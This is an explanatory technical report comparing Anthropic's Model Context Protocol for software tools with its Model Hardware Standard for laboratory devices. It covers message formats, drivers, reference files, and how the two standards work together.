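# The Model Hardware Standard and the Model Context Protocol compared

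## What are the two standards, and how does MCP connect an AI to software?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to work with software tools and data, such as calendars, databases and file stores. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification that AI agents use to discover and operate physical devices, such as microscopes, pipetting robots and robot arms. Both come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and anyone can read the specification and build on it. Anthropic began developing MHS with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia, and on 27 August 2026 opened it as a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. The company plans to make MHS open source later, but no public text of the standard had appeared by early December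 2026, so claims about MHS rest on what Anthropic and its partners have said.

In this report, a model is a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot look anything up or move anything on its own, so it needs a harness, which is software that reads the model's output, passes on any command it contains and returns the result to the model. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps in this way, issuing commands and reading the results.

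Most programs and many devices have a programming interface, or API, which is a set of commands that other software can send them. A weather service's API might accept the name of a city and return a temperature. A protocol is an agreement about what form messages take and what each one means. A driver is software that translates general commands into those a particular device accepts. A word processor can print on hundreds of printers because each printer has a driver, and MHS applies the same idea to laboratory and factory equipment.

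### The integration problem

Programming interfaces differ between products, so connecting an agent to a tool usually means writing an adapter for that pair. If an organization has 5 agents and 20 tools, and every agent needs every tool, it needs 5 × 20 = 100 adapters. If all of them share one interface, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation of its side, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25. Adding another tool then requires one more implementation instead of five more adapters.

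The figure of 100 is a maximum, since few organizations connect every agent to every tool. By this count, a shared interface would save no work for a laboratory that uses one agent with 20 tools and never plans to change the agent, because it would need 21 implementations instead of 20 adapters. A shared interface mainly reduces work when someone else has already written the other side of the connection. Once a calendar's maker publishes an MCP server, the builder of a new agent has no calendar-specific work left to do.

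Anthropic made the same case when it launched the protocol. Its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says that each new data source needed a custom implementation. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), similarly presents MCP as a way to avoid building a separate plugin for each model and tool. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic's technical staff called MCP "kind of like the USB for AI to software connection", as Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (2026). With MHS, Anthropic applies the argument to equipment. It says that laboratories and factories typically spend weeks or months setting up and integrating their hardware, often with specialists building each connection by hand.

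The idea is older than either standard. Code editors once had the same problem, because each editor needed separate support for each programming language. The Language Server Protocol gave editors and languages a common interface, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification names it as an inspiration.

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three components: the host, the server and the client. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as the Claude Desktop app or a code editor with an assistant in it. It acts as the harness, passing text to and from the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to a server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a host can run many clients, but each client communicates with exactly one server. A host that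 uses separate servers for a calendar, a folder of files and a company database therefore runs three clients.

An MCP server may run on a remote machine or be a small program on the user's own laptop. It is often separate from the underlying service. A calendar's MCP server, for example, is typically a thin layer that translates MCP messages into commands for the calendar's existing programming interface.

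Because each server has its own client, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs. A calendar server, for example, cannot see a question the user typed earlier about a medical bill. But the model receives results from every server, and its next request to one may include information from another. This is one reason Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, advises clients to show users the inputs to a tool before sending them.

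The arrangement also leaves most of the difficult work to the host. One of MCP's stated design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build. The host handles permissions and consent and combines material from different servers, so a developer building a calendar server can focus on calendar functions.

### What a server offers

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. A table in the 2025 Model Context Protocol documentation shows that they differ mainly in who decides to use them. The model decides when to call a tool, a named operation such as writing a file. The application decides when to attach a resource, a piece of data such as a file's contents. The user picks a prompt, a ready-made template, perhaps from a menu or by typing a slash command. A calendar server might offer tools for finding and creating events, this month's entries as a resource, and a "plan my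 week" prompt.

Tools are the part of MCP that matters most for a comparison with MHS, because a model acts through them. Every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally lists the values the tool accepts and their types. It may also have annotations, which describe its behavior, and an output schema for its results. The description matters more than most software documentation because the model relies on it to choose among tools. A vague description can lead to the wrong call even if the tool's code works.

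The list of tools a server offers can depend on the caller. For example, a server may show a delete tool only to callers whose credentials permit deletion. Under the current rules, it may not vary the list between connections for any other reason.

### Messages and transports

All MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general-purpose convention that predates MCP. JSON is a way of writing data as text in named fields. RPC stands for "remote procedure call", which means that one program asks another to run a named operation. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines three types of message:

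- A request carries an identifier, a method (the name of the operation) and usually some parameters.
- A response repeats the identifier, so that the client can match it to the request, and contains a result or an error.
- A notification has no identifier and gets no reply. Servers send notifications to report progress on a slow job, or to announce that their list of tools has changed.

These messages mean the same thing however they travel. A separate *Overview* (2026) from Model Context Protocol lists two standard transports. The local one is stdio, short for "standard input/output". Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange messages, one per line, through text channels that the operating system provides. On launch day, Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described a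 first version that worked this way, with the Claude Desktop app running servers as local processes.

Clients connect to servers elsewhere on a network through Streamable HTTP, which uses the web's ordinary protocol. The server has a single web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate HTTP POST. The server answers with one JSON object or, if the work takes time, with a stream of progress notifications that ends in the response. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to copy the protocol version, the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, so a company's gateway can route or block a call without reading its body. The server must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a caller could get a forbidden operation past the gateway by naming a permitted one in the headers.

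### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant when their next dentist appointment is, and the host has a client for a calendar server. The server is imaginary, but its messages follow the current revision of the specification.

The client first has to find out what the server can do, so it sends a request with the method `tools/list`. The server returns the definitions of its tools, and one of them might look like this:

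```json
{
  "name": "find_events",
  "description": "Search the user's calendar by keyword and date range",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "keyword": { "type": "string" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["keyword"]
  }
}
```

The reply also includes how long the client may treat the list as current (five minutes in the specification's example), so the client doesn't have to repeat this step before every question.

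The host now places the tool definitions in the model's input together with the user's question. What follows happens outside MCP. The model produces output that names `find_events` and supplies a keyword and two dates. Model providers have their own formats for such output, and the host converts it into an MCP call. It can also pause here and show the proposed call to the user, since the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse one. If nobody objects, the client sends this:

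```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
    "arguments": {
      "keyword": "dentist",
      "from": "2026-12-05",
      "to": "2026-12-31"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool and its arguments, and the client filled in the rest. The `_meta` block states which revision of MCP the client is using and which optional features it supports, in this case none. The server checks the arguments, searches the calendar through that product's own programming interface, and replies:

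```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Dentist: Thursday 10 December 2026, 14:30"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client matches the reply to request 7, the host adds the text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer for the user. For a longer task, such as moving the appointment to a free afternoon, an agent would repeat this loop several times to find the entry, search for an opening, change the booking, and then check that the change took effect.

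MCP reports errors in two ways, depending on whether the model can probably fix them. If the client names a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed message, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code. If the model supplies "next Thursday" where the tool expects a date, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in words. Clients should pass that explanation to the model, which can then correct the date and try again.

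Sometimes the server needs information that only the user has. If the user has separate work and family calendars, the server can reply with a result of type `input_required` and a question about which one to search. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached and a new identifier. The client in the example declared no support for such questions, so the server could not have sent it one.

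### From sessions to self-contained requests

This exchange was longer in the first revision of MCP, which required a handshake before any work could begin, as Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2024) describes. The client sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client sent a notification that it was ready. Both sides relied on the agreed version and capabilities until the connection closed.

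In that first version, a client using HTTP also kept a stream open to receive the server's messages and posted its own messages to a separate address, according to the early Model Context Protocol transport rules. A March 2025 revision replaced this with Streamable HTTP but kept the handshake. A server could still issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request.

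This arrangement suited a single program on a laptop, but it worked much less well for large online services, which run many identical copies of a server and use a load balancer to spread requests among them. If one copy issued a session identifier, the others had no record of it. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy every time or maintain a store of sessions that all the copies could read. The Model Context Protocol proposal to remove the handshake cited scalability, reliability and simplicity. Some servers never had this problem. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, points out that sessions were optional for server developers.

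The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removed the handshake and sessions. MCP is now stateless, so each request contains everything the server needs to process it. The calendar call above therefore includes its own version number and list of capabilities. A server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection, so any copy of a server can answer any request. A client can call a new method, `server/discover`, to learn a server's capabilities in advance, but it does not have to. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the stateless core as one of the changes developers had requested most.

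Only the protocol is stateless, so the calendar still keeps its entries. When several calls belong together, the server can issue a handle, which is an identifier for whatever the calls have in common. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, and the model includes that identifier each time it adds an item. Model Context Protocol (2026), the earlier announcement of the release candidate, argues that handles are often better than hidden sessions because the model can see them, reason about them and carry them from one tool to another. It bases this on the maintainers' experience and gives no measurements. Handles work only if the model copies the right identifier into each call. On a server without a login, anyone who obtains the identifier can use the basket, so the specification recommends random identifiers that expire.

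A less prominent change affects any tool that does more than look things up. Earlier revisions let a client resume a broken response stream and recover lost messages. The new revision removes this mechanism, so a client whose stream breaks must send the request again as a new one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This is harmless for `find_events` but may not be for a tool that creates events. The server must treat the broken stream as a cancellation, but it may already have made the entry, in which case the repeated request will book the dentist appointment twice unless the tool's author has guarded against duplicates.

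The July revision also stopped servers from sending their own requests to the client's side over an open stream. They can now request information only within a reply, using `input_required`. Support for long-running jobs moved into an optional extension called Tasks, in which the server returns a handle for the job and the client checks on it periodically. Three older features are being phased out but will keep working for at least a year. One of them is "sampling", which lets a server request text from the host's model.

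Servers from before July 2026 may still use the handshake. A client that supports both old and new servers can test a local server by sending `server/discover` first. If the server returns an error that the client does not recognize as part of the new revision, or does not answer within a reasonable time, the client falls back to `initialize`.

### What MCP leaves to the server's author

MCP standardizes how an application finds a tool, calls it and gets the result. The server's author alone decides what the code does in between. The imaginary `find_events` could do what its description says and also send a copy of every entry to a stranger, and the messages between client and server would look exactly the same. Clients must therefore treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The current Model Context Protocol overview describes tools as arbitrary code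 execution and calls for the user's explicit consent before a host invokes any of them, but it also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and sanitize what they return. But it leaves each server's author to work out what that involves for a particular service. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, stores passwords and other secrets. The threats in *Security model for Vault MCP server* include false output from the model, malicious instructions in the input, and a remote server whose tools change after the user has approved them.

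The input schema can do some of the checking. If an author declares that a meeting's length must be from 5 to 480 minutes, the server will reject a request for 5,000. But the schema covers only the values in the call. It can't check whether the room is free, or whether the person asking has the authority to cancel a meeting of forty people. Those facts depend on circumstances at the time of the call, so if they matter, the author has to write code to check them.

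The same goes for the consequences of an action. A tool named `delete_event` might move an entry to a bin for thirty days or erase it permanently. The request and reply can be identical in both cases, so the model can rely only on the author's description to distinguish them.

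## How does MHS let an AI operate a machine?

MHS grew out of work on microscopes at Janelia. Virginie Ruetten, a scientist in the campus's Ahrens lab, uses a rig that combines a two-photon microscope, which builds an image by scanning a laser across tissue, with cameras and other equipment. The rig used to need seven programs from different vendors. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the preview by the IT company noze, someone had to launch the programs in a fixed order. The detectors ran in MATLAB, a language for technical computing, and the cameras ran in other software.

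### One dictionary for the whole rig

MHS began with an idea from Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist in Janelia's Spruston lab, to keep the state of every device in one dictionary in shared memory. In programming, a dictionary is a list of names with a value stored under each. Shared memory is a region of a computer's memory that several programs can open at once. For example, the dictionary might contain `stage.x = 1.25` and `camera.exposure_ms = 20`. The stage's software keeps `stage.x` current, and the camera's software can read it to label each image with a position, regardless of who made the stage or what language its software uses.

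Before MHS, a scientist who wanted a camera and a microscope stage to work together had to build a custom integration between them. "Every device you add complicates the picture," Bast said, as quoted by Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. If seven programs all exchange data directly, they need 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 integrations, one for each pair, and an eighth program adds seven more. With a shared dictionary, seven programs need seven connections and the eighth adds one. Total work still rises with each device, but the work of adding one no longer depends on how many are already there. Ruetten reports that connecting a new camera used to take days and now takes minutes.

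Like the 100 adapters in the earlier count, the 21 integrations are a maximum. The dictionary also removes only the work of moving data. Someone still has to decide that the camera should wait until the stage stops, and write that rule. Ruetten's comparison also covers two changes at once, because Bast says the agent speeds up the setup too. Some of the saving may come from having an AI write the connecting code, which a lab could do without any standard.

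Bast also says that devices communicate at "bare-metal speed", or about as fast as the hardware allows. That is plausible for programs on one computer, which can read shared memory almost instantly. Programs on different computers have to send values over a network, which takes longer. One MHS setup at Carnegie Mellon University spanned three computers, but Anthropic has not explained how the machines keep their copies of the state in sync.

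### Read, write and discovery

Anthropic describes MHS mainly in terms of drivers, which accept two basic commands, read and write. A read gets a value from the device, such as the current temperature, and a write sets one, such as the target temperature. The driver hides the differences between devices' programming interfaces. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of one machine that supports only Python code while another uses Java. The driver fits with Bast's dictionary if it keeps its device's entries up to date and passes on any changes that other programs make, though the public accounts do not state this explicitly.

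Two commands, read and write, can cover a lot of equipment because equipment differs mostly in the values being read or written. Writing a new target position to a robot arm makes the arm move. Reading from a camera can return an image. But an action such as "start the run" does not obviously set a value. A driver could treat it as a write that changes an entry from "idle" to "running", but Anthropic has not said whether MHS works this way.

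The most detailed public description of a single driver comes from MBF Bioscience, which makes ScanImage, a program that runs laser-scanning microscopes. The company is testing its MHS driver and has not yet released it to customers. Before a session, an agent can set the scan's geometry, timing and channels. During the session, it can read images as they arrive, each with a record of its region, channel and timing. It can also monitor the scan's progress and the system's health, which helps distinguish a slow run from a failing one. It can change only a short list of settings while the scan is running. ScanImage already controls scanners, stages and focusing devices from many vendors, so one MHS driver can cover a group of devices.

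An agent also has to find out which devices are present. MHS makes each device discoverable in a standard format, so that agents and devices can find each other across a network. Anthropic has not published the mechanism, but Strands Robots, a library that Amazon Web Services supports, gives an idea of what discovery involves. It connects agents to robots over its own network. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that each new robot announces itself and then keeps signalling that it is still there, so an agent that joins late can see every robot without a central list. In a pre-release version, a developer can switch from this network to MHS by changing one setting, without changing the agent's code. MHS must therefore offer broadly similar functions, although it may find devices in a different way.

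Discovery lets people write instructions without naming a particular machine. Tetsuwan Scientific, one of Anthropic's early partners, has a laboratory platform that accepts a step such as spinning a sample at 15,000 rpm for five minutes. The platform searches the network for a suitable centrifuge and converts the instruction into that machine's settings.

### Tags and the reference file

An agent that can find a robot arm and send it commands may still not know enough to use it safely. Anthropic's example is the arm's weight. Suppose two arms accept the same command, which takes a position and a speed, but one has 4 kg of moving parts and the other has 30 kg. The same code can move both, because the motors and the manufacturer's control software handle the difference. But at 1 meter per second, the light arm carries about 2 joules of kinetic energy and the heavy one about 15, so the heavy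 arm will do more damage if it hits something. It may also need a stronger mount. An agent might read all the control code without learning the arm's weight. It could perhaps estimate the weight from the motors' power use, but only after it had started moving the arm.

An MHS driver includes tags, which are notes in ordinary language. They record facts about a machine that people usually keep in paper manuals, in computer files or in their heads. In an example from SiliconANGLE, a tag might list the wavelengths a sensor can detect. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory* reports that a vendor can also specify the speeds and angles an AI may use with a heavy arm. But only the laboratory's staff would know some facts, such as whether a shelf of glassware is within the arm's reach.

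Users can type the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The interview may help because experienced operators often do not think to write down what they do by habit. A question such as "What do you check before you start?" could prompt them to mention it. But the agent has to ask the right question, and the user has to know the answer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in digital and physical settings, points out that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that its tags are complete.

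From the tags, the driver generates a reference file that describes what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic has not published the format. For an imaginary laboratory incubator, the file might contain information like this:

- It measures air temperature in degrees Celsius, and whether the door is open.
- An agent can adjust the target temperature.
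- The driver rejects any target below 4 °C or above 42 °C.
- Warming from room temperature to 37 °C takes about 20 minutes, and the top shelf is a degree warmer than the display shows.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to warm this incubator to 37 °C and report when it is ready. The agent finds the incubator on the network, opens the reference file and reads the temperature, which is 22 °C. It then writes 37 as the target. The driver checks that 37 is within the limit and sends the incubator's own command for setting a temperature. A minute later the agent reads the temperature again and gets 22.7 °C. The write changed the setting at once, but the air takes time to warm. Because of the note about 20 minutes, the agent can wait, read again later and report when the temperature reaches 37 °C. Otherwise, it might conclude that the command had failed and raise the target.

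The reference file can contain only what somebody recorded or what the driver's software already specifies, so Anthropic's claim that it gives an agent everything it needs to operate the device is too strong. If nobody had mentioned the warm top shelf, the agent would have no reason to suspect that samples there were at 38 °C.

The driver enforces only some of the items in the file. It blocks a target of 50 °C whatever the model does, but the note about the shelf helps only if the model takes it into account. Anthropic has not explained how a user's typed sentence becomes a limit that the driver enforces. To enforce "Keep the laser low for living samples", the driver would need a numerical limit and some indication that the sample is alive.

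### Code files

So far the model has chosen each command and read each result. This works for an incubator that takes 20 minutes to warm up, but some jobs are too long or too fast for this approach. Suppose a laboratory wants to check a sensor every second for eight hours, which is 28,800 readings. If the model needed five seconds to respond to each reading, it could handle only 5,760 in that time, and the laboratory would pay for every response.

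For such jobs, an agent can write a code file, a script that chains together driver commands for one or more devices. The devices then carry out the steps without waiting for the model. SiliconANGLE notes that scripts also cost less to run than a model that works out each step. People can inspect a script before they use it.

Anthropic saw Claude go through this process while aligning a laser. Claude made an adjustment, looked at a camera image to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this to learn what each adjustment did. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, with no reasoning between steps. For example, suppose turning a screw by 10 steps moves the beam 4 pixels to the right in the camera image. If the beam is 60 pixels too far left, the script can calculate that it needs 150 steps, turn the screw and check the image again, all without using a model.

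The script was deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same commands. The physical result can still vary, for example if somebody bumps the mirror or the screw wears down. Anthropic did not report how often the script succeeded or how misaligned the laser could be at the start, so the example shows how agents can use code files but provides little evidence of how reliable those files are.

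Even a script is too slow for some tasks. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a quantum-computing laser that a hardware control loop corrects within microseconds. A program supervises this loop and steps in when the laser loses its frequency, a job that takes seconds. Claude developed the program beforehand, over many rounds of experiments. A fast machine may therefore need a hardware loop for the quickest corrections, a script for events that take seconds, and a model to write and improve the script.

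According to the company noze, the agent in the early projects generally writes a script and then is no longer involved. That fits QuEra's recovery program well, but QuEra also uses Claude to tune the laser, and Claude was still involved in that process when the company published its account. A script handles only the situations its author prepared for, whether the author is a person or a model. Keeping an agent involved makes more sense when a run is likely to produce surprises and there is time to think about them.

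People can also use the drivers without AI, controlling devices directly by typing commands or writing code, according to Techzine's *New Anthropic standard MHS connects AI to machines*, which cites Ars Technica. Bast's original problem was getting a microscope's parts to work together, and a shared interface helps with that even without a model.

### What MHS cannot supply

MHS works only with devices that software can control, which rules out some equipment. Kemeny told Forlini that Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build new products with the necessary interface and MHS installed. It is also helping them add MHS to existing products.

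Drivers can be written even for some machines that lack a conventional programming interface. A team at Carnegie Mellon wrote them for a robot arm and a plate reader, which measures samples in a tray of small wells. The arm took its instructions from job files that a scheduler picked up from a folder. The plate reader had no programming interface, only on-screen controls. Its driver presumably operated those controls as a person would, in which case a software update that moved a button could break it. A device with only a manual knob would need a motor to turn the knob before a driver could control it.

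The other limit is the model itself. At Genentech, Claude was controlling a pipetting robot when bubbles in a protein solution caused an error. It first tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Once experts told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run. Claude had access to the right commands and could read the error, but it did not understand why the error had occurred. A standard interface does not help a model work out the cause of a problem that nobody has described, although the laboratory could record the lesson for next time.

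Models may need less of this help as they improve. Isola (2026) writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that researchers long considered language models too slow and too weak in spatial and causal understanding to fully control a robot, but that these limitations are "starting to melt away". In an Anthropic demonstration, Claude got a robot arm to pick up an aluminum can without specific training for the task. Anthropic says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

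### What Anthropic has not published

Without the text of MHS, engineers outside the preview cannot write a driver from the specification or check the descriptions above against it. Several technical details would affect how well it works:

- Data types and units. The public accounts do not say whether every value has a unit attached. If it doesn't, one program could write 37 as a Celsius temperature and a driver could interpret it as Fahrenheit. Nor do they say how MHS represents images and other large data.
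- Error handling. An agent needs to know whether a device refused a command, failed halfway through or never received it. As with the duplicate dentist appointment, repeating a command after a broken connection could add a dose of liquid twice.
- Timing guarantees. Anthropic has given no maximum delay for a command and no rule about how old a value may be when an agent reads it. A position that is half a second out of date may be fine for an incubator door but useless for a moving arm.
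- Simultaneous commands. Two agents, or an agent and a person, might write different targets to the same device. MHS could let the latest command win or give one user control for a set period, but Anthropic has not said which.
- Discovery and access. The format of the messages is unpublished, and so is the method a device uses to check who may control it. When noze looked on 29 August, it found no written security model.
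- Conformance tests, which check whether a driver follows the standard. Without them, two manufacturers could both advertise MHS support and still handle the same command differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the reported demonstrations came from Anthropic and the participating laboratories, with no independent conformance program behind them.

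## What carries over from MCP to MHS, and how do they work together?

Published accounts disagree about how MHS relates to MCP. Forlini, in Fortune, describes MHS as "built on" MCP. Techzine calls MHS reminiscent of MCP and says it extends the same principle to physical equipment. Anthropic lists MCP, the command line and code files as three ways for an agent to control hardware. Digital Matters (2026), a technology site, rejects the comparison in the title of its analysis, *Model Hardware Standard: Anthropic Shipped a Driver Layer, Not MCP for Robots*.

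### Is MHS built on MCP?

By Anthropic's account, an agent can use MHS devices without MCP, by typing a command or running a script. The announcement gives MCP as one example of the "standard protocols" through which any harness can reach MHS. On that account, MHS is not built on MCP in the way that MCP is built on JSON-RPC, the convention every MCP message follows.

The phrase can also mean that the designers reused ideas. Spires, in *Building for the Model Hardware Standard*, a post for the cloud company Fastly, writes that MHS builds on the "foundations and learnings" of MCP, and this looser description fits what Anthropic has said. Forlini's wording is not a quotation, so it may be shorthand for the same thing, but it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that every device needs an MCP server. The text of MHS may eventually show that it borrows part of MCP, such as the message format,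 but Anthropic has not said so.

Digital Matters bases its case on Anthropic's description of MHS as a "standardized driver". It argues that a protocol defines how two parties communicate, while a driver defines what one piece of equipment is and what it will accept or refuse. Two practical points follow, and both are sound. A company that already runs MCP servers does not automatically have MHS, because it still lacks the drivers. A laboratory that has never used MCP can reach the same drivers with a typed command.

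But "driver, not protocol" leaves out discovery and communication across networks. Devices and agents can find each other only if there is an agreement on how they announce themselves and format their messages, and such an agreement is a protocol by Digital Matters' own definition. Office printing uses drivers for translation and separate protocols to let a laptop find the printer on the network. MHS covers both jobs, so Anthropic's broader term, "a shared specification", is more accurate than either "driver" or "protocol".

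### The layers from agent to device

The launch diagram reproduced in GadgetBond's *Anthropic opens Model Hardware Standard preview* (2026) shows an agent connected to a single box marked "MHS", with lines fanning out to a microscope, a centrifuge, an incubator and other equipment. MCP does not appear in it, and neither do the drivers. A fuller picture, pieced together from the public descriptions, looks like this:

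```text
AGENT              a model and its harness choose an action
   |
ACCESS ROUTE       MCP server  /  command line  /  code file
   |
MHS NETWORK        discovery, shared state, reads and writes
   |
MHS DRIVER         limit checks, translation
   |
DEVICE INTERFACE   the manufacturer's own commands
   |
DEVICE             heater, motor, camera
```

The position of the network layer is an inference. When the agent's software and the driver run on the same computer, that layer may be only the shared memory that Janelia started with.

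Different people are responsible for different layers. In Digital Matters' version, which has no network layer, the manufacturer supplies the device's own interface, the manufacturer or an integrator writes the driver, and whoever connects the agent sets up the access route. This division helps show who should fix a fault. If an incubator overheats because its driver lists the wrong maximum, the driver needs correcting, and replacing the MCP server will not help.

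### One command by three routes

The command names, messages and errors in the example below are invented, because Anthropic has not published the specification. The incubator's driver declares a range of 4 to 45 °C, slightly wider than the range of the incubator described earlier. The agent has already found the device and opened its reference file, and a researcher now asks for 37 °C.

**Through MCP.** The model's output names a tool and its arguments, and the host's client sends them to an MCP server as a `tools/call` request with these parameters:

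```json
{
  "name": "write_value",
  "arguments": {
    "device": "incubator-2",
    "property": "target_temperature_c",
    "value": 37
  }
}
```

The MCP server checks that the arguments have the right types and passes the write to the MHS driver. The driver checks that 37 is within the declared range and sends the manufacturer's own command to set a new target. It then returns a confirmation, which reaches the model as an ordinary tool result.

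**Through the command line.** Some harnesses let a model run commands in a terminal. Here the model would produce one line:

```text
mhs write incubator-2 target_temperature_c 37
```

The harness runs the command, and a small program passes the same write to the same driver. The confirmation comes back as printed text. This route suits coding agents, which already work in a terminal. Anthropic says many developers use its coding agent, Claude Code, with individual pieces of equipment.

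**Through a code file.** The model writes a script, and the harness starts it:

```python
incubator = find_device("incubator-2")
incubator.write("target_temperature_c", 37)

while incubator.read("temperature_c") < 36.8:
    sleep(60)

print("Incubator ready")
```

The second line has the same effect as the other two commands. The loop then reads the temperature once a minute without involving the model, so a 20-minute warm-up takes about 20 readings and no further model output. Adding a time limit would keep the loop from running forever if the heater failed.

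Anthropic says the routes also work together, so that a single line of code can direct several devices. For example, an agent might save the script above and start it later with one MCP call.

If the researcher asks for 60 °C, the driver compares 60 with the maximum of 45, refuses the write and sends nothing to the incubator, whichever route the request takes. The agent learns of the refusal differently on each route. Through MCP, the server could return a result with `isError` set to true and a sentence such as "60 is above this device's limit of 45 °C", which the model can pass on to the researcher. On the command line, the program would print a similar message and exit with a failure code. In the script, the refused write would normally raise an error and stop the run. If the script ignored errors, it would continue to the loop and wait for a temperature that the incubator was never going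 to reach, and the model might not learn of the refusal for hours.

An MCP server could catch the mistake earlier if it offered a dedicated tool for setting this incubator's temperature, because the tool's input schema could declare a maximum of 45. The general `write_value` tool in the example serves every device, from incubators to lasers, so no single maximum in its schema would suit them all. A check in the MCP server also covers only requests that arrive through MCP. All three routes go through the driver, so it is the natural place for a limit.

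Even there, the limit has gaps. A program that sends the manufacturer's commands directly would bypass the driver, and Anthropic has not said whether MHS can prevent this. The driver would also accept 44 °C, which is within the incubator's range but would probably kill a culture of human cells.

### Fastly's prototype

Fastly runs servers around the world so that its customers' software can respond from near each user. Shortly before MHS appeared, Fastly published edge-mcp, an MCP server designed for this network. The week after Anthropic's announcement, Spires reported that Fastly had copied edge-mcp and begun extending the copy to physical devices.

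The part that handles MCP messages, which Spires calls the protocol engine, needed no changes. It already checked each caller's identity and permissions and validated the arguments before running any tool. Fastly had designed it to refuse by default, so that a caller can use a tool only with the specific permissions the tool declares. The developers put the new functions in the code that runs after those checks:

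- The server compares each call with the limits in the device's description before forwarding it.
- It restricts how often an agent can use a particular device, because repeated commands can wear out hardware even when each one is legitimate.
- It logs every decision with a disguised form of the caller's identity and a number that links related entries.

The log omits the raw arguments of each call. This protects confidential data, but after an accident with the incubator, an investigator would need another source to find out which temperature the agent had requested.

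The unchanged engine is good evidence that MCP can carry commands to equipment, but weak evidence about MHS. MCP leaves the content of a tool to the server's author, so the engine would also have needed no changes to work with a payroll system. Fastly also worked without a published specification. Spires calls the result a "prototype proposal" for what a secure version might look like, promises updates as the standard takes shape, and reports no test on a physical device. Fastly summarizes the project as MCP support for MHS, which puts it at the access-route layer of the diagram.

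An agent that gets no reply over a slow connection may repeat its command, as with the duplicate dentist appointment, and Spires warns that a robot arm could then break whatever it is holding. How much repetition matters depends on the command. Writing a target of 37 °C twice has the same effect as writing it once, but telling an arm twice to move 5 mm further moves it 10 mm.

Running the MCP server close to the agent solves only part of this problem. By Fastly's estimate, a distant server can add up to half a second to each call, so an agent that makes 40 calls could spend 20 seconds waiting. Fastly can place a copy of the server in every data center, and a nearby copy can list the tools or reject a request for 60 °C almost at once. But a permitted command still has to travel to the laboratory where the incubator is.

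### MHS inside Strands Robots

Strands Robots, the Amazon-backed library whose discovery system the previous section described, puts MHS at a different layer. In this library a robot is itself a tool that the agent can use, and a network that its developers call a mesh connects the robots. A developer chooses what the mesh runs on:

- Zenoh, the default, is a protocol that links robots directly on a local network. It is fast enough for a person to steer a robot remotely.
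- AWS IoT Core is Amazon's cloud service for connected devices. It suits robots in different places, and gives each one its own security certificate.
- MHS is the third option, available so far only in a pre-release build for participants in the research preview.

Strands Agents reports that reads, writes, discovery and shared state all run over MHS after the switch. It does not say in its post whether other mesh functions, such as a command that stops every robot at once, also work over MHS.

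The published example contains no MCP server. The agent calls a tool inside its own program, and the library passes the command to the MHS network. This is the clearest public case of an agent using MHS without MCP, and it is evidence against reading "built on" literally. It is also evidence against "driver, not protocol", because MHS can replace Zenoh and AWS IoT Core, which are means of communication.

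The library can simulate a robot arm on a laptop, and in the pre-release build the simulated arm can join an MHS network and appear to agents as a device. A laboratory could rehearse a procedure with the simulated arm, then switch to the real one by changing a setting. The rehearsal would miss problems caused by anything the simulation leaves out, which might include a shelf of glassware next to the real arm.

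### The two standards point by point

| Feature | MCP | MHS | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Any | Any, according to Anthropic | Carries over |
| Shared interface | For software tools and data | For physical devices | Carries over |
| Descriptions for a model to read | Tool descriptions | Reference file | Carries over |
| Discovery | A client asks a known server what it offers | Agents and devices find each other on a network | Carries over and expands |
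| Commands | Any number, named by the server's author | Read and write | New |
| Device state | No standard form | Devices share it | New |
| Physical facts | No dedicated place | Tags | New |
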